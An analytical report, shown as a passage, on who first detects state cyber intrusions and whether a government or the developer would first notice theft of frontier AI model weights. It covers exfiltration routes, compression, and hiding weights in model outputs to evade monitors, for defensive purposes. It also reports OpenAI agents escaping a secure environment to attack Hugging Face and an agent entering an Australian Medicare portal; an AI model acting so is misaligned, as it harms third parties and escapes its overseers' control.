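| 2024 | 43% | 11 days |
| 2025 | 52% | 14 days |

In all the other cases, the victim heard from someone else, and this long series does not separate attackers from helpful outsiders. Victims detected a larger share of intrusions themselves in 2017 and 2020 than in 2025. The jump from 6% to 37% in a single year seems more likely to reflect a change in the kind of client that hired Mandiant than an improvement in security.

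Dwell time fell much more steadily, but partly for reasons that have little to do with vigilance. Between 2020 and 2022 it dropped from 24 days to 16, even though victims were detecting far fewer breaches themselves. Attackers who announce themselves to demand money could explain both changes, since the demand ends the dwell time and the breach isn't counted as detected by the victim. In 2025 the median dwell time for breaches that the attacker announced was seven days.

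The number of cases is fairly small. Mandiant reports more than 500,000 hours of investigation, but its percentages suggest that it investigated 412 breaches. With that total, its shares for 17 industry categories and its figures for dwell time all match whole numbers of cases. The same reasoning gives 54 ransomware cases and 67 cases in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Self-detection in that region rose from 41% to 60% in one year, a difference of about 13 cases that a slightly different set of clients could have produced.

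Mandiant's internal and outside categories also do not match the division between victims, vendors and governments. Mandiant counts an alert from a security product on the victim's network as internal detection, although a vendor built the product and may have written the rule that triggered the alert. When a government department finds an intruder in its own email, that also counts as internal. The outside category combines police, national response teams and security companies, so readers cannot tell from it how many warnings came from governments.

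Governments gave the first warning in at most 34% of these cases, and almost certainly fewer, because some of the warnings came from companies. This limit covers private warnings as well as public ones, since the figures come from investigations rather than press reports. But it applies only to organisations that hired Mandiant, so it leaves out victims that got all the help they needed from a government agency or dealt with the intruder alone. It also doesn't show how often an agency knew of an intrusion and kept it to itself.

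### Why these figures do not describe espionage

Excluding ransomware changes the totals surprisingly little, even though its operators have to reveal themselves. In Mandiant's figures for cases without ransomware, which made up 87% of the total, victims detected 53% of the intrusions, outside parties reported 37% and attackers announced 10%.

These figures are the closest available to a split for espionage, but they also cover many other intrusions. They include intrusions by thieves who threaten to publish stolen data without locking any files, and by North Koreans who used false identities to get hired as remote IT workers. Mandiant classed 16% of the hacking groups it encountered in 2025 as espionage groups and 41% as financially motivated. It could not determine the goal of another 37%.

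A rough calculation shows that the published totals are compatible with victims having detected all of the espionage cases or none of them. If there were 358 cases without ransomware, victims detected about 190 of them and outside parties reported about 132. If espionage made up 16% of all 412 cases, as it did of the groups, there were about 66 espionage cases. All 66 could be among the 190 that victims detected or among the 132 that outsiders reported.

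Dwell times suggest that outsiders report a larger share of espionage than of other intrusions. The median for espionage was 122 days in 2025. The median for all breaches that outsiders reported rose from 11 days in 2024 to 25 in 2025, while the median for those that victims detected fell from 10 days to 9. Over the same period, espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of all groups. If victims had detected most of the additional espionage, the median for breaches they detected would probably have risen too. The evidence is weak, because the North Korean IT workers also had a median of 122 days, and outsiders may have reported many of them.

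The 393-day figure for intrusions involving the BRICKSTORM backdoor is an average, which a few very long cases can raise, so it is not directly comparable with the median of 122 days. It may also rest on very few cases, since Mandiant found BRICKSTORM in 1.2% of its 2025 investigations, which would be five out of 412. Multi-year intrusions certainly happen, but one or two more cases could change the average a great deal. Measured dwell times can also be too short because, as with Storm-0558, the oldest logs may be gone.

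### Counting victims or counting campaigns

Mandiant counts each investigation of a breached organisation, but a campaign can involve many organisations and has only one first detection. Counting organisations instead of campaigns can therefore reverse the result. Storm-0558 reached 22 organisations, and the State Department was the first to notice. If the other 21 all learned of it from outsiders, 95% of detections would be external in a count of organisations, while in a count of campaigns there would be one detection, by a victim.

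Warnings from outsiders could therefore outnumber self-detections even if a victim always raised the first alarm, provided that each alarm led to warnings for many other victims. Counting organisations shows how a typical victim is likely to learn of an intrusion, but it is a poor guide to who first recognised that a campaign existed.

Counting operations rather than targets can also change the trend. Using EuRepoC's database, Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger (2026) report in *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* that the number of separate operations in the European Union fell from 211 in 2024 to 179 in 2025, while the number of targets rose from 357 to 388. They connect this to attacks on suppliers and digital service providers, where one break-in can affect many customers.

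### What EuRepoC records

EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* is much broader than a count of one firm's cases. Its latest complete version lists 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024, which researchers gathered from more than 220 public sources and 600 Twitter accounts. However, its field for detection and disclosure records only who first made an incident public.

The field has six possible values, and they make governments particularly hard to find:

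| Who first disclosed the incident | What the category can conceal |
|---|---|
| Media, with no further information on the source | An official who leaked a government's discovery |
| Victim | A private warning from a vendor or an agency |
| IT-security company | A client that noticed the intruder and hired the company |
| Attacker | A victim that already knew and had kept quiet |
| Another third party, or the authorities of another state | A foreign intelligence service, grouped with campaigners and whistleblowers |
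| Authorities of the victim's own state | A company that alerted those authorities |

A newspaper citing unnamed officials revealed that the NSA had discovered Chinese hackers in Japan's defence networks. Under these rules, a coder could reasonably credit the media, even though the NSA found the hackers. If the US government had announced the discovery itself, the coder would have put it in the same category as a report by Amnesty International.

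Coders can also enter more than one value, so the shares for the six values can add up to more than 100%. In an example from EuRepoC's codebook, a victim tells a journalist about an attack but publishes nothing itself, and coders credit both the victim and the media.

The dataset also records the kind of attacker, so a researcher could select the incidents attributed to states or their affiliates and see who disclosed them. This would give a reasonable picture of who publicises state hacking, but it would leave out state intrusions that nobody has yet attributed, and attribution can be slow. Bendiek and colleagues note that Germany officially blamed a Russian state group in 2025 for the August 2024 breach of its air traffic control agency, though press reports had pointed to Russia soon after the breach.

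The answer would also depend on which files the researcher used. EuRepoC revises entries as new information emerges, and experts have not fully reviewed its latest data. One of its files has a row for each pair of attacking and victim states, so an incident that hit five countries can appear five times. Counting those rows would give extra weight to whoever disclosed the campaigns that hit the most countries.

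### How secrecy distorts the public record

Any count of public cases has a selection effect, because some kinds of case are more likely than others to enter the record. The effect can be large. Suppose that of 100 intrusions, governments find 40 first, vendors 30 and victims 30. Suppose also that governments publish 10% of theirs, to protect their sources, while vendors publish 80%, because discoveries are good advertising, and victims publish 30%, mostly when the law requires it. The public record would then contain 4 cases found first by governments, 24 by vendors and 9 by victims.

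| Who found it first | Intrusions | Share made public | Public cases | Share of the public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 40 | 10% | 4 | 11% |
| Vendors | 30 | 80% | 24 | 65% |
| Victims | 30 | 30% | 9 | 24% |
| Total | 100 | | 37 | 100% |

Governments found the most intrusions, but a reader of the public record would rank them last, far behind vendors. That ranking would be wrong even if every published case were accurate.

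Correcting for this by working backwards requires the share of cases that governments publish, which outsiders do not know. The four public cases could be everything that governments found, 10% of 40 discoveries, or 1% of 400. If vendors and victims still found 30 each, governments would have been first in 6% of all the intrusions if they found only four and 87% if they found 400, with the same public record either way.

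Secrecy can also lead to the wrong party being credited with a detection. Suppose that vendors later found 12 of the 36 intrusions that governments had kept secret, and published them without knowing that an agency had detected them first. Vendors would then be credited with 36 of 49 public cases, or 73%, and governments' share would drop to 8%. A historian could not correct the record without access to classified files.

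None of this proves that governments have a large store of secret discoveries. Public cases understate how many intrusions governments have found if governments keep any secret, but they can still overstate governments' share of the total if victims are more secretive than governments. Suppose governments find 10 of the 100 intrusions and publish half of them, vendors find 30 and publish 80%, and victims find 60 and publish 10%. Governments would then have 5 of the 35 public cases, or 14%, which is more than their true share of 10%. Victims have reasons to keep quiet, including lawsuits and falling share prices.

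Counts of detections leave out intrusions that nobody finds. If the first example included 100 undetected intrusions as well, governments would have found 20% of all intrusions instead of 40%, and half would have no first detector. The missing intrusions also probably differ from the detected ones, because the most careful intruders are the hardest to find, so the counts overrepresent intruders who made mistakes.

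Tomlinson and Valerio (2026) write in *Key findings from the 2026 Public Sector M-Trends report and beyond* that some state espionage groups have stayed undetected for more than five years. In Mandiant's 2025 figures, 0.2% of cases, probably a single case, had lasted at least five years. An intrusion that began in 2020 and was detected in 2025 would have been missing from five years of statistics.

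### Companies that count and sell

Security companies' commercial motives can also affect how they present their figures. One of the headline figures from 2025 is accurate but gives a misleading impression.

Kutscher reports that when one criminal group breaks in and passes its access to another, the median time to the handover is now 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The main reason is that the first group often installs the second group's malware during the break-in. The second group can then wait before using it. Tomlinson and Valerio, who work for Google, present the figure much more dramatically, warning public agencies that an infection can lead to an encrypted network before an analyst has time to open a ticket. They recommend Google's products for "machine-speed" detection.

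But Mandiant found that intruders in ransomware cases had typically been present for nine days before anyone detected them. The 22-second figure measures when a second group gets access, so it is little help in estimating how long defenders have before the damage is done. Intruders could encrypt a network within minutes, but the figure does not show that this is usual. The exaggeration suits what the company sells, which is a reason to check how a vendor defines a figure before relying on its headline.

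Some security researchers criticise their own industry's counts. Ransomware gangs run leak sites where they name victims who refuse to pay, and security companies often count the posts to measure extortion. Google counted 7,784 posts in 2025, an increase of 48%, according to CyberScoop. Stark, a researcher quoted in the article, called the sites a "pretty poor" measure that the industry had relied on too much. Some gangs make claims that are not credible, or present old breaches as their own new work. Other researchers told CyberScoop that the posts are still useful for spotting changes in which sectors the gangs target.

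Counts of espionage do not have this problem, because spies do not run leak sites. But public counts also depend on what interested parties choose to announce, and a vendor gains little from reporting that a customer noticed the intruder first. This probably inflates vendors' share of the credit for first detection, but none of these figures shows by how much.

### Which claims survive

No one role, whether government, vendor or victim, is reliably first to detect intrusions, and a few well-documented cases are enough to show this. The State Department noticed Storm-0558 before Microsoft did, and a private company recognised the SolarWinds campaign after several others, including a government agency, had seen signs of it.

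The public record almost certainly leaves out some government discoveries too, because it is unlikely that all of them have leaked. In 2020, American officials told Japan about an intrusion into its defence networks, but the public learned of it only in 2023. For almost three years, any count based on public sources would have missed a case that a government apparently detected first.

The counts cannot be used to rank governments, vendors and victims as first detectors of espionage. For a company that wants to know whether it can wait for a warning, Mandiant's figures are the better guide because they include warnings given privately. Outsiders of all kinds together gave the first warning in only about a third of cases among Mandiant's clients. The share could be much higher for espionage, but a company that relied on this would be guessing, because nobody has published the figure.

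## Whether a government would know first that a frontier model was stolen

With no count to settle the matter and no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by a state to learn from, anyone who expects a government to know first about such a theft is reasoning from other cases. The argument has four premises:

1. Outsiders often learn of state intrusions before the victims do.
2. Among outsiders, only governments can see the thief's side.
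3. Stealing weights resembles past espionage in the ways that matter for detection.
4. Intelligence agencies would be looking for such a theft and would recognise it when they saw it.

So, the argument concludes, a government would know first.

Here, a government "knows" only when it recognizes that the model was stolen, not when it merely has a signal. Even if outsiders often detect intrusions first, they may not do so in a particular case, and an agency that can enter foreign networks may be in the wrong one at the time. Those two general points could at most make it likely that a government would know first, and how likely depends on how well they hold for AI developers.

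### Whether a developer is like other victims

Outsiders often learn of a breach before the victim does. Few of the telecom companies that Salt Typhoon entered seem to have noticed, and outsiders gave the first warning in about a third of the breaches that Mandiant investigated in 2025. But many such warnings are possible only because the hackers have several victims. Microsoft could warn the Commerce Department about Storm-0558 because the State Department had already raised the alarm. A state that wants a frontier model has only a handful of developers to choose from, and one successful theft may be enough. If its hackers use servers and tools they have used nowhere else, no earlier victim's discovery can lead investigators to the developer.

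Hackers may not manage to target the developer alone. They might reach it through a supplier with many customers, as the SolarWinds hackers reached their victims, and any of those customers might notice the intrusion first. An outside warning is therefore still possible, but probably less likely than in past large campaigns.

A developer also knows that it is a target and, unlike most victims, can afford good investigators. Whether this is enough depends on the attacker. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts and set out five levels of security for model weights. A developer at level 3 could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. At level 4 it could stop most ordinary operations by leading state hackers, and at level 5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach level 5.

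In *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing level 2 or getting solidly to level 3. She is well informed, as she co-leads an industry group working towards level 5, but her estimate is more than a year old and she acknowledged that developers do not publish this information. If it was roughly right, a state that made stealing a model its priority would have been well ahead of the defences. A developer can still notice an intruder that it fails to stop, as FireEye did, but it would be unwise to assume it would do so quickly.

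### Who else can see the thief

Companies can sometimes see the attackers' side too. Anthropic read the instructions that the GTG-1002 hackers gave its model, and a company that rents out servers can examine what its customers do with them. But these companies lose sight of hackers who move to other computers. Only an intelligence agency could lawfully enter a foreign service's network and watch a stolen model arrive, or recruit an informant who had seen it. The premise therefore holds in a narrower sense, because only governments can follow the weights all the way to the thief.

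A government with this ability may still not use it in the right place, as when the NSA apparently missed the SolarWinds hackers. A state that had stolen a valuable model could also keep it on computers with no outside connection. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, China similarly isolates the data centres where it concentrates its AI work, and American cyberattacks on them do little serious damage. The scenario is evidence only that informed people found this plausible.

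However, a thief who keeps a frontier model isolated gets less use from it, because running it on a large scale takes many chips and many staff. Each additional person who knows where the model came from could become an informant or mention it on a tapped phone. A government's chances of finding out should therefore improve over the months after a theft, but the developer also has those months in which to find out first.

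### What the theft would leave behind

As in past espionage, someone who steals a frontier model leaves the original in place and can use the copy in private, but a model involves far more data. Storm-0558 downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department, which would total 6 gigabytes if they averaged 100 kilobytes each. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, more than 160 times as much.

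A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, and dividing that by the speed of the connection gives the time a copy takes to leave.

| Speed of the transfer | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |

According to RAND, the size of frontier models should make their theft easier to monitor or prevent. A thief who quickly copies the file causes a surge in outgoing traffic. To stop a 13-minute transfer, an analyst would have to understand the alert and cut the connection almost at once, unless software did so automatically. But a developer that was too late to prevent the theft could still be the first to know about it.

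A slower transfer is less conspicuous but gives the developer more time to notice it. If a developer had a 1% chance of noticing each day, it would have about a 61% chance of noticing within 93 days. An intelligence agency also gets more time, but it has to be watching the right hackers, while the developer can always monitor its own network.

How much a transfer stands out depends on what traffic is normal. *AI 2027* puts the outgoing capacity of a large data centre at around 100 gigabytes a second. At that rate, a terabyte could leave in ten seconds, and a theft at 10 gigabits a second would use little more than 1% of the capacity. A developer that monitored only total traffic might notice nothing unusual. It would do better to monitor each server, especially those with no reason to send much data out. The State Department caught Storm-0558 in a similar way, because it knew which applications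 normally read its mail.

A thief may not need the whole terabyte. RAND notes that models perform decently with 4 bits per weight, which would halve the file in this example, and that even a quarter of some models might provide dangerous capabilities. It advises developers to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the file size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that compression could cut the time for a covert transfer from months to days, based on a simple model and tests on small open models.

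One response is to limit how much data can leave. For level 4, RAND suggests hardware that restricts a protected site's yearly output to a small share of the weights' size, such as 5%. For a 1-terabyte model this is 50 gigabytes a year, so the full file would take 20 years to leave, and a version a tenth of the size would take two. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The low limit helps to explain the dispute, since 50 gigabytes a year is about 260 words of plain text a second, far too little for a site that answers questions from millions of people.

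According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), an intruder who controlled a single server could hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary responses to customers. A developer looking for strange connections would miss this, because the traffic would go to people who appeared to be users. The paper proposes checking how far responses depart from what the model would be expected to produce. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports experiments with a monitor of this kind. On all four models tested, the monitor caught the simpler attack every time, typically within the first 15 responses, and raised no false alarms on the matching innocent traffic. More careful attacks could sometimes stay below its threshold.

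The size of the weights file therefore gives a developer an advantage that victims of email theft lack, though a skilled thief can reduce it. The advantage does not extend to the ideas behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect AI techniques and design know-how, points out that such insights have no "size defense". Some of the most valuable could leak in an overheard phone call, which no traffic monitor would catch. A government with an informant in a foreign laboratory may then have a better chance than the developer of learning that someone has stolen an idea.

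### Three ways to take the weights

The size of the weights file helps a developer detect a theft only if the copy leaves through a network that the developer monitors. This is most likely when hackers break into the developer's systems remotely. The first sign would then probably be in the developer's own records of who read the weights or what left its servers. RAND recommends recording every sensitive interaction in a system where entries cannot be edited afterwards.

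RAND also suggests planting a fake copy of the weights that no employee has reason to open, so any attempt to read it would be a much clearer signal than unusual traffic. But many experts doubt that such decoys work, and a thief with inside information might know which copy was real.

If the hackers have compromised a company that hosts the developer's computers, they may be able to copy the weights without creating an entry in the developer's logs. The host would then probably have the first signal, in its records of machine access or outgoing traffic. But it might not know which customer files matter, and it might regard a large transfer as routine, because customers often move large files between data centres. (Some developers own their data centres and so are their own hosts.) RAND expected that standard cloud services would not meet its level 4 requirements, partly because they include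 keeping the weights on physically separate machines.

Of the three routes, a compromised host most resembles SolarWinds. Hackers who got into a large cloud company could reach many of its customers, and another customer might notice before the developer or the host did. An outsider could therefore well know first, but that outsider would more likely be another company than a government.

An insider could avoid the network by copying the weights onto a drive and walking out with it. The transfer times in the table would then be no help in estimating when the developer might notice. The insider may also be allowed to open the files, so even a complete log would show only an authorised employee at work. Thiergart said that developers still sometimes kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, where an insider could take them even more easily. She cited a Google engineer who left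 with more than 500 documents about chip design, but did not explain how Google found out.

Colleagues may notice an insider before any software does. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of these cases, other people had noticed worrying or changed behaviour before the arrest. The figure excludes insiders who were never caught, who may have behaved more normally.

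| Route | Who probably has the first signal | What it might be | Why it might go unrecognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intrusion | The developer | An unusual reading of the weights, or a server sending too much data | The intruder is using an employee's account |
| Compromised cloud host | The cloud host | Unexpected access to a machine, or a large outgoing transfer | The host does not know what the file is |
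| Insider copying | The developer, perhaps through a colleague | An employee opening more files than the job requires, or behaving oddly | The employee has permission to open them |

These are only judgements. A government does not seem the most likely to get the first signal in any of the three cases, but its chances are best with an insider. RAND warns that a foreign intelligence service can recruit an employee while posing as, for example, a campaigner who wants the company to be more open. A colleague might then report the employee's odd behaviour, and the company might dismiss the employee without realising that a state was involved. A government agency that was already watching the recruiter could understand the whole operation before the employee had copied anything.

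### Whether the developer would notice

The first signal of a theft is of little use to a developer that fails to recognise it. An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how well a leading developer might recognise one, although it was not a state intrusion and nobody is known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. OpenAI's AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. The Center for AI Safety reports in its newsletter that the agents had got onto the internet from a supposedly secure internal environment.

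The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began. So Hugging Face recognised the attack before OpenAI did, even though it came from OpenAI's computers. This matters for model theft because stolen weights would also leave a developer's computers as unauthorised traffic, and a terabyte sent at 10 megabits a second would take about nine days to leave.

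Theft of a model's weights could be easier or harder to detect than this attack. OpenAI may guard its weights more closely than the environment where the agents were running, and the attack need not have involved anything like a terabyte of outgoing data. But Hugging Face could see that it was under attack and had told the public four days before OpenAI identified the source, whereas a state copying a model's weights would leave no second victim to report it.

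The investigation afterwards also showed that signals can be hard to interpret. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, said that the agents' messages and logs were so voluminous and complicated that investigators had to rely on other AI models to assess them, and that the models' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details (Fortune, 2026). Software might do better at spotting a fast theft, because a sudden surge in traffic is much easier to detect than the purpose of a mass of messages. It would probably have more trouble with a slow theft disguised as normal work.

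Some developers may have relied on a poor indicator of theft. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, described a conversation at one AI laboratory to The Washington Times (2024). A security official there had reportedly told an employee that the laboratory was not worried about Chinese theft, because no model resembling its work had appeared in China. The story is weak evidence about developers in general, since Harris heard it from an insider relaying the conversation and Gladstone would not name the laboratory.

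The official's reasoning, if Harris reported it correctly, was poor. The absence of a similar model is reassuring only if a thief would have released one, and a state can study a model or use it for intelligence work without publishing anything. Suppose states have stolen the weights of 20 out of 100 developers. If the thieves publicly reveal one theft in ten, 18 of the 20 victims will see nothing suspicious, and neither will the other 80 developers. A developer that sees nothing then still has an 18% chance of being a victim, compared with 20% before it looked. If thieves revealed nine thefts in ten, the chance would fall to about 2%, and seeing no similar model would be good evidence against a theft.

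The publicly known leaks probably make it easier to overestimate how likely a theft is to be noticed. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites news reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Copies of both appeared online, so their makers were almost certain to find out. A thief who wants to keep an advantage would keep the copy secret. A similar model appearing in China would not prove that the weights were stolen, since its makers might have developed it independently or trained it on the original's answers.

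*AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, has the developer notice the theft first. In February 2027, China steals a model from a fictional American company, OpenBrain. An AI system that monitors the company's traffic "detects an anomalous transfer", and OpenBrain's leaders tell the White House. In a note beside the story, the thieves use an insider's credentials to help take about 3 terabytes in under two hours, after fooling or disabling the live monitoring. *AI 2027* does not explain how the transfer was still detected. Perhaps a different monitor caught it, or the same one caught it late.

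The same note assumes that Chinese spies had been inside the company for years and had occasionally stolen code and technical secrets, which it says is much harder to detect than a theft of weights. That agrees with Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' point about size. In the scenario, the company discovers the theft of the model first, even though its government was already paying close attention to the model. A scenario is not evidence of what would happen, but this one was written by people who had thought about such a theft in detail.

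### Whether an agency would recognise a stolen model

Agencies have reasons to look for stolen models. US officials have publicly warned that Chinese companies are using distillation to copy American models, so somebody in government is following the subject. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) cites a former FBI director who said the bureau was opening a new counterintelligence investigation related to China every 12 hours. Arnold considers this work too reactive because it catches spies after they have got in.

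Arnold supports a bill that would have the NSA's AI Security Center write a playbook for protecting advanced AI systems, including advice on detecting threats. Better advice could help developers detect a theft themselves, but writing the playbook would not let the NSA see into their networks. Most of the leading developers outside China are American, so the legal limit that hampered the NSA over SolarWinds would apply again. The NSA might not see the hackers until the weights went abroad.

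An agency that did intercept the file might not realise what it was. Weights are a very long series of numbers, and a careful thief would encrypt them or send them in pieces. The agency would not normally have a copy of the developer's model for comparison. Brown and colleagues find that a watermark, a hidden mark in the weights themselves, could be a cheap and effective way to trace a stolen copy. But an agency would need to have the weights and know what mark to look for, which probably means asking the developer and so alerting it that something was wrong.

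An intelligence agency could learn of the theft more easily from what people said about it than by identifying the stolen file from its contents. With the kind of access that Dutch intelligence reportedly had to Cozy Bear, it could read the orders to steal the model. But even good access does not guarantee that a warning is understood quickly. The Americans reportedly took months to grasp the Dutch warning about the Democratic Party.

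RAND's interviews offer some support for the view that governments know much that the public does not. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. This doesn't show that governments discovered those attacks before the victims did, since the victims may have reported them privately. Some of the attacks may also have been operations by the experts' own governments.

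Arnold relays Gladstone's conclusion, in an April 2025 report, that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to important American AI secrets, including model weights. Gladstone seems to have had unusual access to people inside the industry. But this likelihood is the firm's own assessment, and the firm does not identify a stolen model or anyone who detected the theft.

Even if every premise is reasonably likely, a government may be unlikely to know first, because several things have to go right together. Suppose an agency has a 50% chance of having access to the right hackers, and when it has access, it recognises the theft half the time, so it recognises 25% of thefts overall. Suppose the developer recognises 40%, independently of the agency. If the agency were always faster when both recognised a theft, it would be first in 25% of thefts and the developer in 30%. Neither would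 recognise the remaining 45%.

The percentages are invented, and different ones would change the order. But even on the generous assumption that the agency was always faster, it would be first in more than half of all thefts only if it both had access and recognised the theft in more than half of them. If those two chances were equal, each would have to be above about 71%. An agency might do that well against a group it had watched for years, but no public evidence shows that any agency does so against all the states that might want a frontier model.

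## Which way warnings would travel

Whoever first recognises that someone has stolen a frontier model still has to tell the people who can act on it. An intelligence agency that sees the weights abroad needs the developer to fix the security flaw that allowed the theft, and a developer that finds the flaw needs the agency's help to learn where the weights went. Either might first hear of the theft from a cloud host or a foreign government.

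| Direction of the warning | Who decides to warn | What they can reveal | What delays them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government to developer | The agency that holds the intelligence, often with the FBI making the call | A few technical traces, without anything that would expose the source | Clearing the information for release, and finding the right person to tell |
| Developer to government | Executives and their lawyers | The developer's own logs and account records | Doubt about how serious the breach is, and fear of publicity or lawsuits |
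| Cloud host or other vendor to developer | The vendor's security staff and lawyers | What happened on that developer's machines, but not on other customers' | Not knowing which files matter, or fear of blame |
| One government to another | Intelligence chiefs or ministers | Often a conclusion without the evidence for it | Protecting the source, and distrust between the two |

The table generalises from a few cases. A warning may have to pass through several of these stages before it reaches anyone who can use it.

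### The FBI's calls to the Democratic National Committee

A government can be right about an intrusion and still fail to get its warning across. *The Perfect Weapon*, a New York Times investigation (Lipton, Sanger and Shane, 2016), describes how FBI agent Adrian Hawkins telephoned the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the US Democratic Party, in September 2015. He wanted to warn it that hackers known as "the Dukes" had compromised at least one of its computers. Dutch intelligence was reportedly watching the same group, also called Cozy Bear, at the time. The DNC switchboard put Hawkins through to the help desk.

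The help desk passed the call to Yared Tamene, a contractor who ran the DNC's IT. He gave his account under oath in August 2017, in the House Intelligence Committee's *Interview of Yared Tamene Wolde-Yohannes*. The agent asked him to look for traffic to a web address with a particular ending, but did not say when the traffic had occurred or which machines had sent and received it. Tamene's team searched its logs and found nothing. The team then found an article about the Dukes by the security company Palo Alto Networks and searched for the traces it listed, again without success.

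From then on, the agent called or texted at least once a month about similar activity. Tamene understood that the information came from other intelligence agencies and was three weeks to a month old by the time he heard it. He was grateful for the calls but found the information "frustrating in how redacted it was".

The FBI had also asked the DNC to investigate discreetly, in case the hackers were watching. Tamene therefore kept the matter out of the DNC's email and told his supervisor about it only in person or by phone. The advice was sensible, but following it left no written warning that someone more senior might have seen.

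Tamene put his level of concern at four or five out of ten. By December his team suspected that its firewall was not recording the right traffic. The team got approval to buy a new one and began running it in March 2016. In April the team found evidence of the intrusion, and Tamene's concern rose to ten.

Lipton gave a less flattering account in WBUR's *Inside The Russian Campaign To Hack The U.S. Election* (2016), saying the technician had not believed the caller was from the FBI. Tamene told the committee that he took the warning very seriously, though by then he had been publicly criticised and had reason to defend himself. He could also have doubted the caller and searched the logs anyway. It is clearer that the warning was slow to reach the DNC's leaders. The Benton Institute's *The Perfect Weapon*, a summary of the Times investigation, says nearly seven months passed before top DNC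 officials heard of the attack and hired specialists.

The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the DNC had not taken the attacks seriously enough, but that it was up to the FBI to approach somebody more senior, according to CyberScoop's *Intel Committee blasts FBI for not notifying Russian hacking victims*. The FBI's cyber division was already supposed to give victims "meaningful information" under procedures that EPIC (2017), a privacy organisation, obtained through a lawsuit. FCW's *Senate's latest Russia report backs new rules for cyber vendors* reports that in August 2020 the committee recommended a clear policy on how to escalate a warning.

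The news did not travel well inside the government either. The third volume of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* reports that most of the administration officials interviewed, including the national security adviser, Susan Rice, and the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, Michael Daniel, recalled learning of the breach from the news media. The DNC had taken the story to The Washington Post, which published it on 14 June 2016. By then, some agencies had known about the breach for nine months, apparently without the knowledge of the White House officials responsible for such matters.

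A frontier developer would probably handle the call better than the DNC did. It has a security team, and the FBI should know whom to ask for. A vague warning might be more useful to it than to the DNC, which had to search all its web traffic for something it could not identify. If an agency said only that it had seen a certain model's weights abroad, the developer could start with the records of who had read those files. But it would still want to know when the theft happened, and an agency protecting its source might not say. If the agency suspected an insider, it would also have to choose its contact carefully, since calling the wrong person could alert the thief.

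### What a developer may keep to itself

A government gets a warning from a developer only if the developer decides to send one. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about its technology. OpenAI told its staff that April but did not alert the FBI or any other law enforcement agency, according to Fortune (2024), and the public learned of the breach only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024. Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system* adds that the board knew in April 2023. The hacker had reached a forum where employees discussed upcoming technology, but not the systems that held OpenAI's model code or user data.

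According to Business Insider, two people familiar with the incident told the Times that OpenAI's executives decided not to tell the public about the breach because the hacker had taken no customer or partner information. The company thought the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, and did not consider the breach a threat to national security. It said it had found and fixed the flaw.

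For a breach of this size the decision is understandable, and nothing public contradicts OpenAI's view of the hacker. But the loss of customer data is a poor test of whether a breach matters to national security, because a thief could copy all of a frontier model's weights without opening any customer files. OpenAI also reached its view of the hacker without consulting the FBI, which might have recognised the methods from another case, so no agency could have corrected the company if it had been wrong.

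The breach alarmed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager at OpenAI, who sent the board a memo setting out his concerns. The directors therefore knew the facts and at least one employee's objections, but the breach stayed private for about another year.

A developer can also be slow to warn because it does not know what has happened. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. The intrusion involved no hostile state, and nobody stole a model.

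At least six weeks passed before OpenAI knew, and another 10 to 40 days before it told the government, depending on when in August it found out. OpenAI may have spent some of those days establishing the facts, which is reasonable before calling a foreign government. The theft of a model might lead to similar delays, first before anyone reads the logs correctly and then while executives decide whom to call. The comparison is loose, because a company may investigate the theft of its most valuable asset faster than an agent's visit to somebody else's website.

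### Warnings from vendors and from other governments

If thieves took the weights through a compromised cloud host, the host might have to warn the developer. The two companies already have a contract and each other's contact details, so this warning should be easier to deliver than the FBI's to the DNC. The host can also show the developer records from its own machines without exposing a secret source. But it cannot readily share evidence from other customers, which may be what shows that the activity is part of an attack.

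AI has one partial precedent. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service the previous autumn and had told OpenAI. Microsoft was OpenAI's cloud host, partner and largest investor, so it had good reason to report the activity. A host whose own mistake had enabled a theft would have a reason to wait, as SolarWinds did when Palo Alto Networks asked about similar attacks. Customers can also warn vendors, as when the State Department alerted Microsoft to Storm-0558.

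Governments also warn one another, and a foreign intelligence service might see a stolen model arrive. It would probably tell an American agency first, which would then have to decide what it could pass on to the developer. Acting on the warning could take months, as it did after the Dutch warning about the Democratic Party and the American warnings to Japan.

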